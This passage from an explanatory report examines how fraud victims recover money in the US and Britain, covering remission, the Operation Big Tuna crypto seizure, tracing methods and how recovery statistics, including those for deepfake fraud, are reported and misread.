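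Whether banks share the money matters a great deal to victims whom the refund rules leave out. Suppose banks have refunded £1,500,000 of the £2,000,000 that A's ring took. If banks and victims share the £240,000 in proportion to their losses, each recovers 12% of what they lost. If the banks take nothing, the victims with the remaining £500,000 of losses recover 48%. A judge who thinks banks are better able to absorb the loss has a good reason to put those victims first.

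American regulations are clearer on this point. If the Justice Department agrees, anyone who has compensated a victim, such as a bank or an insurer, can receive forfeited money up to the amount of the victim's loss.

### Remission and restoration in the United States

A US federal court that convicts someone of fraud must normally order them to pay restitution to the victims. It can also order forfeiture to the government. The Justice Department can use forfeited money to repay victims.

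In **remission**, victims petition the US Justice Department with evidence of their losses. Officials decide who qualifies and, if there is not enough money for everyone, generally pay each person the same percentage of their loss. Remission does not require a conviction, so it is possible even if the organisers cannot be brought to trial. In large cases the department hires a private company to run the process. For example, it hired Epiq for the victims of the website Backpage, according to the department's *Large Remission Matters*.

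**Restoration** applies when a court has already ordered restitution. Prosecutors ask the department to hand the forfeited money to the court, which pays the victims named in the order. Victims do not have to petition, but restoration requires a conviction.

The department has discretion over both. A person who claims to own the seized property can instead file a claim in the forfeiture case, and a judge decides it. One notice published by the US Department of Justice gave the recipient 35 days to file, and allowed a petition for remission instead of the claim or as well as it.

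A criminal defence practice in Tampa argues in *Owner and “Non-Owner” Victim in Forfeiture Proceedings* that the government steers victims towards petitions because it then controls the outcome. It also objects that remission reimburses victims for what their property was worth when they lost it. A victim who lost one bitcoin at $20,000 would receive at most $20,000, even if the government sold it for $90,000. Defence lawyers earn fees from contested claims, but the practice describes the regulations on valuation fairly.

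The programme has still returned more than $12.5 billion since 2000, according to the IRS, the US tax authority. In one impersonation fraud, criminals imitated a bus company's email address and persuaded a city to send them about $5.9 million. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Surpasses $12 Billion in Compensation to Crime Victims Since 2000* reports that the government seized and returned $1,187,691, about 20% of the loss.

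Victims can recover the most when the money comes from sources other than the fraudster. FATF praises an American fund that helped more than 40,000 victims recover 91% of their losses. This appears to be the fund for victims of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The fund got most of its money from Madoff's bank and the estate of an investor who had profited from the scheme. Voice-cloning gangs rarely have such wealthy counterparties.

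People who offer to recover lost money may be fraudsters themselves, and a cloned voice would help them too. The IRS page warns that neither the department nor its administrators charge victims to take part.

### Operation Big Tuna

In June 2025 the US government asked a court in Washington to order the forfeiture of 225,364,961 USDT (about $225 million) that it had seized in Operation Big Tuna. The money came from investment scams in which fraudsters befriended people online and persuaded them to buy cryptoassets on fake platforms. Although the case does not depend on deepfakes, the same dispute over the money could arise in any fraud with many victims and one pool of funds.

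The US Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) identifies more than 430 suspected victims and describes compensating victims as the most important aim of the case. A small Kansas bank that failed after its chief executive was caught up in one of the scams also has an interest in the case, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT* (2025). The Crypto Lawyers, an American law firm, has filed claims for more than 100 victims seeking over $70 million.

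Another claimant, Nivie Kaul, had spent nearly three years pursuing the money. IBTimes UK's *Crypto Scam Victims Won $225M Seizure* (2026) reports that she paid for forensic analysis, obtained orders from Turkish courts and pressed American investigators to freeze the funds. In September 2026 she was still trying to establish her claim.

The government opposes such claims. In a filing that appears to belong to this case, quoted by ICIJ, it said that although fraudsters may have misled the victims, "those transfers were made voluntarily nonetheless". This is an argument about ownership. A thief never owns the watch he steals, but someone who obtains it by lying may own it until the victim cancels the transaction. American forfeiture law protects owners but not people who have only a general right to repayment. If the government is right, the victims have only that right and must rely on remission.

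Victims can argue that a court should treat the fraudster as holding the money in trust for them. American courts disagree about when such a trust can defeat forfeiture. Victims who make this argument usually have to trace their own money into the seized property.

Tracing the proceeds involves choosing an accounting method. TRM Labs' *US DOJ Announces Largest Ever Seizure of Funds Related to Crypto Scams* describes how investigators followed the money through 35 intermediary wallets into seven groups of USDT. They used "last in, first out", which assumes that the latest money to enter a wallet leaves it first.

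Suppose Victim 1 sends $10,000 in USDT to a fraudster's wallet on Monday and Victim 2 sends $10,000 in USDT to the same wallet on Tuesday. On Wednesday the fraudster moves $10,000 to another wallet, which the government later seizes. The other $10,000 disappears. The blockchain records the amounts and times of the transfers, but one USDT is the same as another, so the records don't show whose money the government has.

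| Method | Victim 1 receives | Victim 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Last in, first out | $0 | $10,000 |
| First in, first out | $10,000 | $0 |
| Equal percentage of losses | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Investigators can reasonably use "last in, first out" to show that a wallet contains stolen money, because the money is stolen whichever victim it came from. The rule is much less satisfactory for deciding which victim gets paid, since the result depends on the order in which the fraudster happened to move the money.

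Courts have often preferred equal percentages for this reason. In *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924), which arose from Charles Ponzi's fraud, the US Supreme Court refused to let some investors keep money they had withdrawn just before he went bankrupt. In *United States v. Durham* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld an equal distribution of seized money even though one victim could trace much of it to its own payments. The English Court of Appeal also chose proportionate sharing for the investors in *Barlow Clowes v Vaughan* (1992).

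A successful individual claim leaves less for the other victims when the pool cannot cover all losses. Suppose, for illustration, that victims lost $450 million. Sharing the $225 million in proportion to losses would return 50% of each victim's loss. If claimants who lost $70 million recovered all of it, the others would share $155 million to cover losses of $380 million and receive about 41%.

Equal sharing also protects victims who could not afford forensic analysis or did not know about the case. But it gives nothing extra to victims like Kaul, who may have helped to preserve the pool, and under remission officials decide who is paid and when. An order to reimburse the costs of useful tracing before sharing the rest equally would address much of her complaint.

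Hundreds of people have met similar resistance in the case over Chen Zhi's bitcoin. ICIJ reports that the department quickly rejected many claims, sometimes because the victims had no specific evidence linking their losses to the coins. One of their lawyers, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former scam workers and found little that would help. Victims' advocates want a special fund to take over the money.

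An executive order of March 2026 gave the Attorney General 90 days to recommend a programme for returning seized money to victims of cyber-enabled fraud. Bureaucracy Times' *The Strike Force Counts What It Freezes* (2026) found no published recommendation by early December, six months after the deadline.

### Five figures behind a reported success

An announcement about recovered money can refer to any of five sums:

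- **Victims' loss** is what the victims paid, which is usually known only in part.
- **Offenders' benefit** is what the convicted defendants obtained. It can be far below the loss, as it was for the administrator of iSpoof, because other people took most of the money.
- **Amount frozen** is what the authorities have stopped someone from moving. A court may later release it.
- **Amount ordered** is what a court has told the offender to pay, including any hidden property.
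- **Amount collected and returned** is what the authorities have received and how much of it has reached victims. A good report gives both parts separately.

In A's case, prosecutors could truthfully announce a benefit of £2,000,000 or an order for £750,000. The victims can expect about £240,000.

Different stages of recovery are easily confused, as in reports on the US Scam Center Strike Force. By 27 October 2026 it had restrained $1,006,460,156.82 in cryptoassets, according to Bureaucracy Times, which found no public figure for the amount returned to victims. But a television news service ran a headline saying that more than $800 million had gone back to victims, while another version of the same story said the money was frozen. In February the prosecutors' own running total had combined money "frozen, seized, and forfeited", three stages with different legal effects.

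It is also unclear whether the total includes seizures from before the strike force began in November 2025, such as the one in Operation Big Tuna. Adding the $225 million to the $1 billion might therefore count it twice.

Frozen cryptoassets pose a further difficulty because their value changes during the case. Chen's bitcoin fell from about $15 billion to about $9 billion in the five months after prosecutors filed their claim, although no coins had moved.

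The British case of John Burford is much more encouraging. Burford, aged 86, sold trading tips and places in supposed investment funds. On 27 July 2026 a court ordered him to pay £655,951.40, all of his available assets, for return to his victims. The regulator, the FCA, estimated that about 70 known victims would then have received 99% of their original investment, but that figure leaves out any victims who had not been identified.

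The 99% includes payments that Burford had already made to investors, and it leaves out roughly 30 of the more than 100 people he defrauded. It was also a forecast when the FCA published it, because he still had three months to pay. Even so, few deepfake fraud cases could reach a figure that high, because Burford had dealt with his investors under his own name and had bought property with some of their money.

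Another case shows that measured recovery depends on the figure it is compared with. Elie Taktouk defrauded two companies of about £2.5 million through a property development, and they prosecuted him privately. *R v Taktouk*, by their law firm Edmonds Marshall McMahon, reports that in 2023 the court ordered him to pay £4,549,965.29, of which £3,230,811.60 was for the companies. He paid nothing and began serving his default sentence. After an appeal and new evidence about his assets in Nigeria, the court made an agreed order for £1.3 million in November 2025, which he paid in full.

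The companies therefore received 100% of the final order, 52% of the original fraud and 40% of the compensation the court first awarded. The firm presents the outcome as a success, and it is one compared with most frauds, though it took eight years.

The table sets out the five figures where a source gives them.

| Case | Victims' loss | Benefit | Frozen | Ordered | Collected and returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
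| Burford | About £1 million | Not stated | Not stated | £655,951.40 | Not yet paid at the announcement; earlier payments not stated |
| Taktouk | About £2.5 million | At least £4.5 million | Not stated | £1.3 million, after a first order for £4.5 million | £1.3 million, all to the victims |
| Fake bus company | About $5.9 million | Not stated | About $1.2 million | About $1.2 million | About $1.2 million, all to the city |
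| Operation Big Tuna | Not stated | Not stated | About $225 million | Nothing yet, as of September 2026 | Nothing yet, as of September 2026 |

### Reading the British statistics

The latest official bulletin for England, Wales and Northern Ireland came out on 10 September 2026. The older figures below, for the year to March 2024, come from Edmonds Marshall McMahon, which quotes the official series, including the Home Office's *Asset recovery statistical bulletin* (2024).

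| Year to March | Confiscation orders made | Collected on confiscation orders | Collected as a share of orders made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £307.9 million | £128.5 million | 42% |
| 2025 | £223.9 million | £158.0 million | 71% |
| 2026 | £367.3 million | £150.9 million | 41% |

The last column compares money collected in a year with orders made that year, so it is not a collection rate, although writers often treat it as one. Money collected in 2026 may come from an order made in 2019. The share rose to 71% in 2025 mainly because courts made fewer orders, and it fell in 2026 because they made more, including the fraud order for about £64 million.

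The bulletin reports that the authorities recovered £345.3 million in the year to March 2026, including £155.9 million from forfeiture and £38.5 million from civil recovery. The older figure of £128.5 million excludes both, so it is comparable only with the remaining £150.9 million. On that basis, the amount recovered rose by 17% before inflation, rather than nearly tripling.

The Home Office warns readers not to compare one year's bulletin with another's, because it revises past figures. Spotlight on Corruption, using the previous bulletin, put the value of assets restrained in the year to March 2025 at £468.8 million. The new bulletin gives £493.2 million for the same year.

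In the year to March 2026, the authorities restrained, seized or froze £1.1 billion, while victims received £26.1 million from confiscated money. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because much of the £1.1 billion belongs to unfinished cases and drug offences seldom have a victim to repay. A better measure is the share of confiscation receipts that went to victims, which was 17% that year and 30% the year before, when two large cases accounted for £17.7 million of the compensation. Over six years the share was about 17%.

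Very little recovered money comes from cross-border co-operation. The Home Office's *International asset recovery* records £8.0 million in the year to March 2026 from cases in which Britain shared assets with another country, the highest in six years. The series covers only cases in which the Home Office arranged the sharing.

### International totals, and the missing figure for AI

INTERPOL's totals come from police operations rather than a regular statistical series. In September 2025 it announced that HAECHI VI, an operation in 40 countries and territories, had recovered $439 million between April and August. That is about a thousandth of the $442 billion INTERPOL gives for a year's losses to financial fraud. The two figures cover different periods and cases, so the fraction only roughly indicates scale. INTERPOL also counted seized assets as recovered, so $439 million is an upper limit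 on what victims could have received from the operation.

FATF found that more than 80% of jurisdictions perform at low or moderate levels on confiscation. Its assessors judge whether a country's confiscation results fit the crime it faces and the policies it has adopted, so a country can have good laws and a poor rating. The 80% is a share of countries, so it does not measure the share of criminal proceeds that is confiscated.

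No official series appears to report money recovered from AI-enabled fraud separately. The British bulletin classifies cases by their main offence, so a deepfake case counts as fraud or money laundering. The Home Office's *Annexes* (2026) give separate figures for modern slavery, corruption, organised immigration crime and, for the first time, cryptoassets. In the year to March 2026, the authorities seized, restrained or froze £76.2 million of cryptoassets and converted £15.7 million worth into money, but the bulletin does not show how much of either sum came from deepfakes or cloned voices.

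The FBI separates AI cases in its figures for reported losses, but not in its headline figures for frozen payments. Britain could publish an annex on AI cases, like the one on cryptoassets, if investigators marked these cases when they entered them in the national asset recovery database, though they would first have to establish that the voice or face was fake.
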